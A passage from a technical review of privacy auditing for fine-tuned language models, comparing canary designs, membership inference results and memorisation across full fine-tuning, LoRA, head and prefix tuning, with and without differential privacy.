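Nasr and colleagues planted three faults in DP-SGD, each in an implementation with a stated ε of 1.27 for one step. In the first, the code averaged the gradients before clipping them, so one example could still dominate the batch. Every audit method they tried detected this fault. In the second, the random-number generator could produce only 100 different noise vectors. The audit based on μ detected this fault, but two methods that estimated ε directly missed it. In the third, the noise was slightly too small. The audit based on μ detected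 a violation when the true ε was 1.57, while the other methods still missed it at 2.17. These mistakes were realistic, since an official example of DP-SGD for JAX, a widely used programming library, had reused random seeds in a similar way. Nasr and colleagues note that an audit of single steps would probably miss a biased choice of batches.

A certified ε close to the proved one also shows that the proved bound can barely be tightened. A large gap suggests that the proved budget is loose for the tested data and type of attacker, but a better attack might close the gap. For example, with a proved ε of 8 on CIFAR-10, earlier audits that inserted gradients had certified less than 1, and by 2023 the figure was 5.8.

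For the same reason, no audit can prove that a model is private. Jagielski and colleagues write that "it's hopeless to try to anticipate all future attacks", and compare audits to attempts to break a cipher, which can reveal a weakness but can't prove the cipher secure. In one experiment, they trained models on the clothing data without noise. When every model started from the same weights, their attack never failed and gave a lower bound of 4.54, the highest possible from 500 trials at 99% confidence. When the starting weights varied widely at random, the bound was at most 0.27. Neither set of models had any privacy guarantee, but an auditor who saw only the second result might have thought the models were quite safe.

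Fine-tuning usually starts from fixed pretrained weights, so this source of randomness should matter less. An auditor can still guard against the general problem by running the same audit on a model trained without noise, to check that the attack works at all.

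## Which canary texts are memorised most

For years, developers who planted random tokens in their training data and tested for them afterwards reported little memorisation, while other researchers extracted real training text from finished models. Panda and colleagues think the two groups were looking for different things. An extraction attack finds the text a model memorised best, but random tokens may be among the texts it memorises worst. A developer whose canaries are hard to detect can get what *OptiFluence* calls "a false sense of security".

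### Secrets the model does not expect

Developers often used canaries made of 50 random tokens followed by a secret of 50 more. Panda and colleagues instead took 1,000 ordinary texts from outside the training set and added a secret to each, usually a single token. They reasoned that the secret should be very improbable before training, so that even a little training on it would noticeably lower its loss. They compared a random token with four other choices of secret.

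| Secret | How the tester chooses it |
|---|---|
| Rare token | From the least frequent tokens in the fine-tuning data |
| Unseen pair | Two tokens, each unlikely to follow the one before it |
| Model-based | The token that the model itself considers the least likely continuation |
| New token | A token added to the vocabulary and used only in canaries |

The new token works because a language model stores a separate row of numbers, an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. If no training example has contained a token, its row is still untrained, and the model processes it very differently from a token that has appeared in training even once. The developer can delete the extra rows after the test. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemma 2 with a similar canary made of existing tokens that did not occur in the fine-tuning data.

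Panda and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 3 billion parameters, showing each canary to the model about once. Their attack was the simplest available, a threshold on the loss. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, their canaries raised the attack's true positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6% at a false positive rate of 1%.

The next table gives the range of TPRs across six GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the restaurant descriptions in E2E, again at an FPR of 1%.

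| Text on which they trained and scored the model | Random token | New token |
|---|---|---|
| The secret only | 5% to 42% | 57% to 65% |
| The whole canary | 0.4% to 7% | 25% to 45% |

When the loss covered the whole canary, most models' results for random tokens were close to chance. This was partly due to the attack, because some ordinary texts are much easier to predict than others, and these differences can hide the effect of one memorised token. Subtracting the pretrained model's loss, as Mitchell and colleagues do, would remove much of this variation.

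Larger models often memorised even a single random token. The TPR of 42% came from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Making the secret longer also raised the TPR. In another test on GPT-2 XL, the TPR was 56% for eight random tokens and 59% for eight rare ones, so the choice of tokens made little difference at that length. The choice still mattered on the smallest GPT-2, where the TPR was 25% for eight random tokens and 39% for eight rare ones.

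The learning rate could matter as much as the choice of canary. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ on Llama-3.2-1B almost doubled the TPR for new tokens, from 28% to 55%. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rising from 9.4 to 10.1. Comparisons between canaries therefore need to use the same learning rate.

### Auditing a private model with unusual tokens

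Panda and colleagues used their canaries to audit models trained at ε = 4. They planted a random half of the 1,000 canaries in a single training run and made 100 guesses using only the final model's probabilities. From these guesses, they certified lower bounds on ε for the smallest GPT-2 at 95% confidence.

| Secret | Full, E2E | LoRA, E2E | Full, PersonaChat | LoRA, PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
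| New token | 1.04 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Unseen pair | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| Rare token | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Model-based | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Random token | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With 100 guesses, a bound of 1.24 means about 85 were correct, while 0.13 means about 62. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, so new tokens were better than random ones. The gap between 0.37 and 0.13 is only five or six correct guesses and could easily be luck. Unseen pairs were the best choice for one model but no better than random tokens for two others, so relying on them alone would be unwise.

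These results required conditions that favoured the auditor. DP-SGD drew each canary about 100 times during training, and when the run was short enough to draw each canary only about once, the audit certified nothing. The repeated draws do not weaken the guarantee as planting 100 copies would, because the canary is still one record and the privacy accounting allows for them.

The secret also had to follow random tokens instead of ordinary text, which raised the bound from 0.63 to 0.84 in one comparison. Panda and colleagues explain that ordinary text has natural continuations that compete with the secret, while random tokens have none. Finally, the loss had to cover only the secret, because the audit again certified nothing when the loss covered the whole canary.

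A canary containing a new token is a fair way to check a claimed ε, because differential privacy must hold for any starting weights, including untrained embeddings. But no customer's email will ever contain a token invented for an audit, so the result is weak evidence of how exposed real emails are.

### Emails sampled at high temperature

Mitchell and colleagues produced their odd but email-like canaries by asking the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 for an email of about 100 words that someone at a large American energy company might have written between 1998 and 2002. They also asked for interesting details that would make the email unique. The prompt used only general knowledge of the data, so testers can read these canaries and plant many copies without exposing anyone's real messages.

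The sampling temperature T controlled how strange the emails were. A language model normally picks each token with its predicted probability p. At temperature T, it picks tokens in proportion to p^(1/T). Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and another 0.1%. At T = 1, the model picks the first 900 times as often as the second. At T = 2 the ratio falls to 30, and at T = 3 to about 10. As T increases further, all tokens approach equal probability and the output approaches random text.

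At T = 0.8, one canary is about track maintenance that will delay a propane delivery to Midland by about 18 hours. The example at T = 1.5 is still mostly grammatical but contains phrases such as "chunkable, physical assets". The example at T = 2 starts as a normal email and becomes nonsense after a few sentences, and those at 2.5 and 3 turn into fragments of many languages almost immediately. The tests use only the first 60 tokens, so most of the tested text in the T = 2 example is still readable.

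Mitchell and colleagues compared canaries at six temperatures with five older types: random tokens, real Enron emails, invented self-introductions, real openings with an unusual continuation, and a version of Panda's unseen pairs. They mainly used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fine-tuned with rank-64 LoRA for one pass over the emails.

Canaries sampled at high temperatures worked best for membership inference, however many copies of each the researchers planted. Random tokens were much harder to detect unless each canary had 30 copies. Text sampled at T = 3 looks about as meaningless to a human reader as random tokens, but each token still depends on the ones before it. The researchers suggest that this remaining structure makes the text easier to memorise.

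The best temperatures were lower for reconstruction than for the membership test. The researchers counted how many of the model's ten-token continuations came within a given number of edits of the true one, then subtracted the number of successes on held-out canaries, which the model could only have guessed. Canaries sampled at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 scored higher than all the older types. The difference makes sense because a membership test can detect a small rise in the probability of a very strange text, but the model will write the text only if each token becomes more probable than every alternative.

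A model other than the one under test can generate the canaries. Emails that the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 generated at temperature 2 allowed perfect membership inference on the 12-billion-parameter model. The two models share a tokeniser and have a similar design, so using one model's canaries to test another may not work across model families.

### The best temperature rises with rank

Mitchell and colleagues repeated the membership test on Gemma 3 1B with ten copies of each canary, using three LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning.

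| Fine-tuning method | Temperature of the most detectable canaries |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 2.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | Every temperature above 1, and random tokens, reached the maximum score |

With a small adapter, the model memorised ordinary-looking emails most easily. As the rank rose, it could memorise stranger ones, and with full fine-tuning it memorised even random tokens. The researchers conclude that the amount of randomness a model can memorise depends on its capacity. The three LoRA settings used the same learning rate, batch size and scaling, so those cannot explain the trend. The researchers seem to have trained only one model per combination, so the exact temperatures are less certain than the overall trend.

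"Capacity" could simply mean the number of bits an adapter can store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this directly by training adapters on random 64-token sequences, each carrying 704 bits of information, and calculating how many fewer bits the trained model needed to encode them. LoRA adapters on all the main weight matrices of a small model stored 2.4 bits per trainable parameter at rank 1 and 3.4 at rank 16. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also reports that capacity is finite and grows with rank, although in its tests low ranks could store more per parameter.

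The rank-4 adapter probably had enough storage to memorise the random tokens, so something else likely stopped it. Based on the published dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, the adapter has about 3.3 million parameters, which can store roughly 6.5 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The 3,000 random canaries contain about 3.2 million bits. The adapter also has to learn from the emails, but a membership test can succeed when the model has stored only a small part of each canary.

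The number of times the model is trained on each canary is a more likely limit. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on each random sequence about 320 times to reach about 2 bits per parameter, whereas a canary in the rank comparison appeared ten times. In another experiment, they planted random eight-digit identifiers, worth 26.4 bits each, and trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters for three passes. It stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits with four copies and 23.8 bits with 16. All 36 identifiers together contain less than 1,000 bits, so the adapter had enough capacity to store them but needed more repetitions.

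Random text is also harder for the model to predict from the start. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence that carries only 704, because it assigns higher probability to ordinary language. Fine-tuning on random canaries can therefore first teach the model to assign more probability to random text in general. This lowers the loss on planted and held-out canaries alike, so it doesn't help a membership test tell them apart. A plausible email is much more probable under the model to begin with, so training can sooner teach it the details of that particular email.

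### Frozen embeddings

Another possible explanation is that the studies trained different parameters. Mitchell and colleagues applied LoRA to the attention and feedforward layers and froze the embeddings. They drew their random tokens from a multilingual vocabulary of about 260,000, so most of these tokens would be rare or absent in English business emails. Full fine-tuning can change the embeddings of such tokens, but their LoRA runs could not.

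Panda and colleagues normally trained the embeddings as well in their LoRA audits. When they froze the embeddings, the bound on PersonaChat fell from 0.74 to 0.05 for new tokens, from 0.60 to 0 for unseen pairs, and from 0.56 to 0 for rare tokens. The models with frozen embeddings also learned less, with perplexity rising from about 25 to 29 for most canaries and to 45 for new tokens, so weaker training may account for part of the drop.

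With trainable embeddings, rank hardly affected how well Panda and colleagues could detect canaries. The AUC was 0.753 at rank 4, 0.774 at rank 512 and 0.776 for full fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the memorisation happened in the embeddings, so a larger adapter added little. In the experiments on Enron emails, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on random tokens may therefore come partly from the embeddings. The embeddings cannot explain why the best temperature rose from rank 4 to rank 64, since they were frozen at all three ranks. Repeating the temperature comparison with trainable embeddings would help separate the two effects.

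### Training with very little noise

In their runs with very little noise, Mitchell and colleagues used LoRA at rank 64, planted each canary once, and set the noise multiplier σ to 1/256. The formal guarantee was a μ of about 13,000, or about 570 under a more realistic assumption about how often DP-SGD draws each example. Neither guarantee offers any protection, since an attacker can identify canaries almost perfectly at a μ of 7.

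Noise this weak can still affect training. A rank-64 adapter for this model has about 52 million parameters, and the separate random noise added to each forms a vector about 28 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows for one example. That may be why the model needed more than twice as many steps with noise to reach the same loss as ordinary training.

Once it had reached that loss, only the sampled emails had a measured μ above the researchers' threshold of 1.35. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and canaries just below it are still at risk. At a μ of 1.2, an attacker can identify about 70% of the planted canaries at an FPR of 25%, compared with 75% at the threshold.

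After about half as many steps, only canaries sampled at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 were still above the threshold. Those sampled at 2 fell below it, although they had been the easiest to detect at the same rank in ordinary training with ten copies. Clipping may have reduced the influence of the strangest texts most, and a single copy gave the model little chance to learn them. Someone who planted only T = 2 canaries because of the results from ordinary training would have missed the leak.

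### Why the two studies favour different canaries

Panda and colleagues recommend tokens that the model has rarely or never seen, while Mitchell and colleagues had more success with text close to what the model itself would write. Part of the disagreement comes from what they mean by a "random" canary. For Panda and colleagues, it is usually a normal text followed by one random token, while for Mitchell and colleagues it is 60 random tokens. A model that has trouble learning 60 random tokens may still learn a single one at the end of a normal text.

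Their versions of the unseen pair also differ. Mitchell and colleagues took two tokens that each occur once in the emails but never together, and repeated the pair 30 times to fill the 60 tokens. After the first few tokens, a model can predict the rest by continuing the pattern, so there is very little to memorise. Because of this and the frozen embeddings, the weak results for unseen pairs on Enron are poor evidence against the original design.

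Work on secrets in prompts supports this interpretation. Models hardly memorise a random code, despite its being unusual text, if they can copy it from the input. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried adding the previous digit to each digit of a code, then replacing the result with the name of a fruit. The prompt still fully determined the code, but the code was harder to work out. GPT-OSS-20B generally memorised these codes more than codes visible in the prompt and less than hidden ones. Memorisation therefore depends less on how strange a canary looks than on how much error remains after the model has used everything in the input.

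An unusual canary can be useless when the model is trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the text of the secret, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers that it writes itself. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit codes in a question-answering task and trained the same adapter both ways. Supervised training stored 92% of the codes' information, and reinforcement learning stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 answers to its question matched it, so the model was rarely rewarded for the right answer. A canary for reinforcement learning therefore needs a secret that the model would sometimes produce by itself.

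A tester who does not know which kind of canary will suit a model can plant several kinds, such as emails sampled at low, medium and high temperatures, each with its own held-out group. However, canaries in the same run can affect one another.

### The cost to the model

New-token canaries are the easiest to detect, but they can also degrade the model most. Panda and colleagues found that adding them raised perplexity on PersonaChat from 16.1 to 16.7 in ordinary training and from 22.5 to 23.3 at ε = 4. Random tokens, rare tokens and unseen pairs had almost no effect. These measurements were made with the new embeddings still in place, so deleting the embeddings might reverse some of the increase.

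In the Enron experiments, the harm to ordinary predictions came from many copies of canaries sampled at T = 2 or above. Mitchell and colleagues also had the 12-billion-parameter model write new emails and compared them with real ones using MAUVE, a score for how closely two collections of text match. Real emails used as canaries did the least harm, followed closely by canaries that begin with the opening of a real email, but both require access to the private data. Among canaries that don't require this access, sampled emails did less harm than random tokens.

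A company auditing a model for release could plant far fewer canaries than these experiments did. This would probably cause less damage, but it would also make the test less sensitive. Moderate temperatures seem a reasonable compromise because they did well in the reconstruction test and in the runs with a little noise, and they still produce readable emails.

### Leakage through synthetic data

Some organisations fine-tune a model on private text and release only the synthetic text it generates. An attacker then has to find traces of a canary in that synthetic text. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Canary's Echo* that this is possible, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.66 on two datasets. A canary needed 8 to 16 times as many copies in the fine-tuning data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model itself.

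They also found that the strangest canaries, which are easiest to detect in the model itself, are hard to detect from the text it generates. A model asked to write ordinary emails rarely produces anything resembling random text, so such a canary hardly affects the output. They instead combined an ordinary opening with an unusual ending. The opening makes the model more likely to generate similar text, and the ending leaves a recognisable trace in it.

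Mitchell and colleagues obtained a different result with a stronger attack. They fine-tuned a second language model on 100,000 synthetic emails and ran the usual membership test on that model. Training on the whole collection can combine many slight changes in wording that no single email would reveal. The simpler attack scores each canary by how often its pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the synthetic data. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 10% for canaries with ten copies.

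| Canary | Token-pair attack | Second language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opening, unusual ending | 13.7% | 39.4% |
| Sampled at T = 0.8 | 10.5% | 40.2% |
| Sampled at T = 2 | 11.2% | 64.5% |
| Sampled at T = 3 | 10.7% | 52.9% |
| Real Enron email | 10.6% | 31.5% |
| Random tokens | 10.9% | 17.1% |

Guessing would give 10%. With 3,000 canaries in each group, chance can shift the result by about 1.5 percentage points, so the token-pair attack clearly detected only the canaries designed by Meeus and colleagues. With the second language model, emails sampled at T = 2 were the easiest to detect, and even real emails leaked noticeably. Strange canaries had therefore left traces in the synthetic data that the simpler token-pair attack could not find.

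Releasing only synthetic data still gave considerable protection. The same attack had much lower TPRs, between 13% and 17%, when each canary had three copies. For the emails sampled at T = 2, the TPR fell from 64.5% to 14.3%.

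## Full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning compared

Developers usually choose a fine-tuning method for its cost, but the choice can also affect what the model memorises. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues made an early comparison in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022). They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, and Enron emails. They added 50 copies of the sentence "the secret number is 940955" to each dataset. The table gives the exposure of the number in bits, out of a maximum of 19.9.

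| Method | Parameters trained | Wikipedia | Penn Treebank | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 124 million | 1.4 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Head fine-tuning | 39 million | 10.8 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Large adapters | 7.1 million | 14.5 | 12.4 | 2.0 |
| Small adapters | 0.9 million | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Mireshghallah and colleagues describe head fine-tuning as the leakiest method by a wide margin, although the large adapters had higher exposure on two of the three datasets. These figures are rough because each describes a single secret, averaged over three runs. The researchers also picked, for each method, a point in training that balanced privacy and performance well, so the methods may have been trained for different numbers of passes over the data.

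The membership test gives stronger evidence that head fine-tuning memorises more than full fine-tuning or adapters. It compared each text's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original GPT-2. On Wikipedia, at a false positive rate of 10%, the true positive rate was 82% for head fine-tuning, 19% for full fine-tuning, and 15% to 17% for adapters.

The number of trained parameters cannot explain this ranking, because full fine-tuning changes three times as many as head fine-tuning does. When the researchers trained just one of GPT-2's 12 transformer blocks, with 7.1 million parameters, the TPR was 21% to 23% for each of the four blocks they tried, close to the TPR from training all 124 million parameters. Training every other block gave a better balance of performance and leakage than training six consecutive blocks, although both change 42 million parameters.

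They suggest that methods that train parameters throughout the network learn the task faster, and so reach a good validation loss before the model has memorised much. After that point, memorisation kept rising while validation loss stayed flat. Two methods can therefore have the same validation loss but very different leakage simply because one trained for longer.

### Four methods with similar validation loss

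Marek and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, head fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 8 and prefix tuning, with and without differential privacy. Their main model was Pythia 1B. They repeated the tests on four other Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, two GPT-Neo models and two OLMo models.

The researchers also varied how familiar the fine-tuning data was. The familiar data was books, computer code and Enron emails from the Pile, the dataset used to pretrain Pythia and GPT-Neo. Some of the books had been in the pretraining data, while the rest of the familiar texts came from a part of the Pile the models had never seen. The unfamiliar data came from German Wikipedia articles and SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues with summaries. For each method, they searched over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes to find settings that gave similar validation losses.

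Their main attack was RMIA (robust membership inference attack), which needs a reference model. For each text x it computes

r(x) = L(x) / ½(L_ref(x) + 1),

where L is the text's loss under the fine-tuned model and L_ref its loss under the reference model. A low ratio means that the fine-tuned model predicts the text unusually well. The score of x is the share of texts z in a comparison pool for which r(x) < γ · r(z), where the attacker chooses γ.

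The most effective reference was a shadow model, which the researchers trained in the same way as the target but on a different split of the same data. The table gives the resulting AUCs for Pythia 1B, averaged over the datasets of each kind. These AUCs measure how well the attack identifies ordinary chunks of text, not canaries.

| Method | Unfamiliar, no DP | Unfamiliar, ε = 8 | Unfamiliar, ε = 0.1 | Familiar, no DP | Familiar, ε = 8 | Familiar, ε = 0.1 |
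|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Head fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Few real attackers could train such a shadow model. When the attack used the plain pretrained model as the reference instead, the average AUCs at ε = 8 fell to 0.50–0.52 on unfamiliar data and 0.52–0.58 on familiar data. Without DP, this weaker attack still had an AUC of at least 0.92 for every method except LoRA on unfamiliar data (0.66).

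The fairest comparison under DP is on SAMSum at ε = 8, where all four methods reduced the validation loss from 2.75 to between 2.45 and 2.46. The AUCs were 0.62 for prefix tuning, 0.69 for LoRA, 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.98 for head fine-tuning. Despite the similar losses, head fine-tuning also produced the worst summaries, scoring 26.5 for overlap with human summaries, compared with 36 to 39 for the other methods.

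The models had little left to learn from familiar data, and at ε = 8 their loss on code and books fell by at most 0.015 during training. At ε = 0.1, the methods also no longer performed similarly. The loss on unseen books was about 3.0 for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and 3.3 to 3.4 for adapters and prefix tuning.

Marek and colleagues conclude that LoRA protects unfamiliar data best, and the results for the seven models pretrained on the Pile partly support this. At ε = 8, the average AUC was lower for LoRA than for full fine-tuning in all seven, on both kinds of data. But in both OLMo models, LoRA had the higher AUC on unfamiliar data, at 0.94 versus 0.80 for full fine-tuning in OLMo 2 and 0.98 versus 0.94 in the older OLMo.

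Prefix tuning looks very private in some of the other models only because private training ruined them. In GPT-Neo 1.3B at ε = 8, its AUC was about 0.5, but its validation loss was between 11 and 13, which is worse than the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give.

The researchers also conclude that data close to the pretraining data leaks more. Averaged over the four methods, the AUC for Pythia 1B at ε = 8 was 0.78 on familiar data and 0.73 on unfamiliar data. However, the difference came mainly from prefix tuning, and head fine-tuning showed the opposite. GPT-Neo 1.3B also leaked slightly more on unfamiliar data. The evidence is clearer that pretraining on exactly the same text made little difference, since books from the pretraining data leaked about as much as unseen books from the same collection, with average AUCs of 0.76 and 0.77.

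### Canary prefixes

To measure exposure, Marek and colleagues put ten extra tokens in front of 1% of the training texts. They drew these tokens from a small set containing either random tokens, the rarest tokens in the dataset, the most common ones, or invisible characters such as zero-width spaces. After training, they ranked the true prefix against 256 new prefixes of the same type in front of the same text, so the maximum exposure is about 8 bits. The table shows average exposures for Pythia 1B without DP, with results for familiar data before those for unfamiliar data.

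| Canary prefix | Full | Head | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 6.0 / 6.3 | 2.3 / 3.2 | 3.0 / 2.6 | 7.4 / 6.7 |
| Rare tokens | 4.8 / 4.2 | 2.1 / 2.6 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 7.5 / 5.8 |
| Common tokens | 4.9 / 5.5 | 1.7 / 3.2 | 3.3 / 2.4 | 6.4 / 6.3 |
| Invisible characters | 6.9 / 6.8 | 1.9 / 4.8 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.0 / 6.2 |

The paper describes prefix tuning as the method most vulnerable to extraction in one place and the least vulnerable in another. For fine-tuning data without DP, the exposures support the first description. Prefix tuning had the highest exposure in six of the eight comparisons, and full fine-tuning had the highest in the other two, which used invisible characters.

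The claim that prefix tuning is the least vulnerable may refer to text from pretraining. The researchers took 505 passages that a larger Pythia model had memorised in pretraining and counted how many the fine-tuned models could still reproduce. The number usually stayed above 460 after the other methods but fell to about 430 after prefix tuning at ε = 0.1. Even an untrained prefix disturbs the whole model, and adding one raised the loss on German Wikipedia from 2.7 to 5.3. This disturbance could make pretraining text harder to reproduce without protecting the fine-tuning data.

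With DP at ε = 8, the average exposures of all four methods lay between 1.2 and 2.1 bits, close to the 1.44 expected without memorisation, so the test could not distinguish the methods. At ε = 0.1, most exposures were similarly low, but those for full fine-tuning on familiar data were unexpectedly high: 3.7 bits for random prefixes, 3.1 for rare ones and 2.7 for common ones. The exposure for random prefixes was only 1.6 bits at ε = 8, where the privacy guarantee is much weaker. The paper's main text nevertheless describes exposure at ε = 0.1 as close to random guessing.

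### Leakage above the theoretical limit

The AUCs at ε = 0.1 have a similar problem. For independent, randomly assigned records, the AUC at this budget can be at most about 0.525. Full fine-tuning on familiar data averaged 0.75, which would require an ε of at least ln 3, or 1.1. In Pythia 1.4B, full fine-tuning on German Wikipedia reached 0.90, which would require at least 2.2. The excess is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appears in several datasets and models. The AUC of full fine-tuning on unseen books even rose from 0.75 to 0.77 when ε was reduced from 8 to 0.1.

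Tuning the attack probably did not cause this. Marek and colleagues report the best result over several values of γ, which could in principle exaggerate leakage. But with a fixed comparison pool, lowering r(x) never lowers the RMIA score for any γ. Changing γ can therefore create or remove ties but not otherwise reorder the texts, which leaves little room to inflate the AUC. Consistent with this, RMIA and a simple ratio of losses had AUCs within about 0.02 of each other on Pythia 1B when both used the pretrained model as the reference.

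The shadow model is a more likely cause. With the pretrained model as the reference, every AUC for Pythia 1B at ε = 0.1 was between 0.50 and 0.52, within the limit. The target models were the same, so the excess depended on the reference. Marek and colleagues do not explain how they drew the shadow model's split. If it contained the non-member texts, the shadow model would have a lower loss on them, and this alone would help separate the two groups.

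How much it would help depends on how the shadow model was trained. If that model also had a budget of 0.1, the two models together would have a budget of 0.2 for each text, and the cap on the AUC would be 0.55, which is still too low to explain 0.75. A shadow model trained without DP could explain any AUC, even if the target had memorised nothing. A shadow model that used the same random seed as the target could too, because both models would receive the same noise and the ratio could cancel much of it. The DP guarantee relies on the attacker not knowing the noise.

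Related records could also have contributed. The guarantee covers a single 256-token chunk. If the researchers kept each book's chunks together when they split the data, an attacker could use what the model had learned from the whole book. Eleven related chunks have a combined budget of 1.1, which permits an AUC of 0.75. Consistent with this, the AUCs for full fine-tuning were highest on books and code, at 0.76 to 0.80, and lower on emails and dialogues, at 0.66 and 0.62. Prefix tuning and LoRA did not show this pattern.

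None of this rules out an error in the private training itself. The exposure test used no shadow model, yet it showed unexpectedly high leakage in full fine-tuning on familiar data at ε = 0.1, the setting with the highest AUCs. Perhaps the clipping or noise failed in those runs.

The AUCs at ε = 0.1 are poor evidence of leakage, and a poor basis for the paper's advice to use budgets below 0.1, until someone repeats the experiment with a documented random split and an independent shadow model. The AUCs at ε = 8 don't exceed any theoretical limit, but they come from the same attack, so their exact values are doubtful too. The ranking of the methods is somewhat more reliable, provided that each shadow model used the same method as its target.

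### A study in which LoRA memorised the secret

Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, found almost the opposite ranking without differential privacy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia articles, with about 90 copies of "The secret code is hzdh0831" making up 0.25% of the training examples. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 8, prefix tuning, and P-tuning, which trains a small network to produce extra vectors for the model's input.

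Without differential privacy, full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the maximum exposure, while prefix tuning and P-tuning had much lower exposures. This contradicts earlier studies in which LoRA had the lowest exposure.

A membership test on news articles gave a similar ranking. The test samples text from the fine-tuned model, trains a reference model on that text, and compares how the two models' probabilities change when a passage is slightly reworded. On GPT-2 XL without DP, the AUC was 0.98 for full fine-tuning and above 0.80 for LoRA, but only about 0.60 for prefix tuning and P-tuning.

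With DP, all four AUCs fell to about 0.58, and reducing ε further made little difference. Exposure also fell sharply for full fine-tuning and LoRA, even at ε = 50, where DP guarantees almost no privacy. Prefix tuning again became much worse at predicting text, especially in GPT-2 XL. Du and colleagues therefore advise against using it with DP, and found that full fine-tuning gave the best balance between performance and privacy.

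Repetition can explain much of the disagreement about LoRA. The code appeared about 90 times in each pass, whereas Marek and colleagues gave each selected text its own prefix. Noor and colleagues found that LoRA models rarely reproduced personal details that appeared once but reproduced many of those that appeared often. LoRA's advantage for a customer's single email may therefore disappear for a phone number repeated in every email's signature.

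The disagreement about prefix tuning may come from the size of the prefix. Du and colleagues used a prefix of 30 positions, which takes about 0.55 million parameters in GPT-2 if its vectors are stored directly. Marek and colleagues report 130 million parameters for their prefix in Pythia 1B. These are very different methods, and the larger one has far more capacity to memorise.

The exposure scores are also hard to compare. Du and colleagues ranked the code among 1,000 candidates generated by the fine-tuned model. A model tends to generate strings to which it assigns high probability, so a code it had memorised only slightly could rank near the bottom. The same code might have had a high exposure if it had been ranked against random alternatives, as is usual. The low scores for prefix tuning and P-tuning therefore show that the code was hard to extract, but they are weaker evidence that the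 models had not memorised it.

Two other studies are consistent with some of these results. In *PrivLM-Bench* (2023), the average exposure in GPT-2 and T5 models rose with the number of canary copies under full fine-tuning and prefix tuning, but not under prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors only at the input. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that when several parties trained a model together, LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of ten in the best case.

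### Why LoRA often leaks less

LoRA's small capacity is the most obvious explanation. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on medical reports on drug side effects and found that memorisation rose with LoRA's rank but levelled off at higher ranks. The small adapters in GPT-2 also had much lower exposures than the large ones.

But capacity must mean more than the number of trainable parameters. In Pythia 1B without DP, prefix tuning trained 130 million parameters and had a higher exposure for random prefixes than full fine-tuning, which trained a billion. Head fine-tuning trained 100 million and had a lower exposure on familiar data than LoRA, which trained 1 million. LoRA also memorised the code hzdh0831, so it has enough capacity for any single secret. A limit on capacity is more likely to matter when a dataset contains thousands of different secrets that each appear only once.

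Another possibility is that LoRA models learn less of everything, which probably explains much of LoRA's apparent safety under DP on familiar data. For each dataset and type of prefix, LoRA's exposure at ε = 8 was within about 0.01 bits of its exposure at ε = 0.1. The private LoRA models had probably hardly changed from the pretrained model, so the test ranked the prefixes almost as it would have before fine-tuning. Such a test provides little evidence of how well LoRA would protect data the model had learned from.

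Without DP, learning less does not fully explain lower memorisation. On SAMSum, LoRA and prefix tuning had almost identical validation losses of 2.31, but the exposure of random prefixes was 1.9 bits with LoRA and 7.4 bits with prefix tuning. This comparison is not conclusive, because the search for similar losses covered 1 to 32 passes. If prefix tuning needed many more passes, its canaries also appeared many more times. Its training may also have continued into the phase in which validation loss stays flat and memorisation rises.

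The choice of training settings can also distort comparisons between private models. Because of the effect Hu and colleagues found, a method that happens to need a large batch or a high learning rate may look leakier than it is. To separate the effect of the method from that of its settings, researchers would need to plot memorisation against validation loss throughout training, for several settings of each method, as Mireshghallah and colleagues did for GPT-2.

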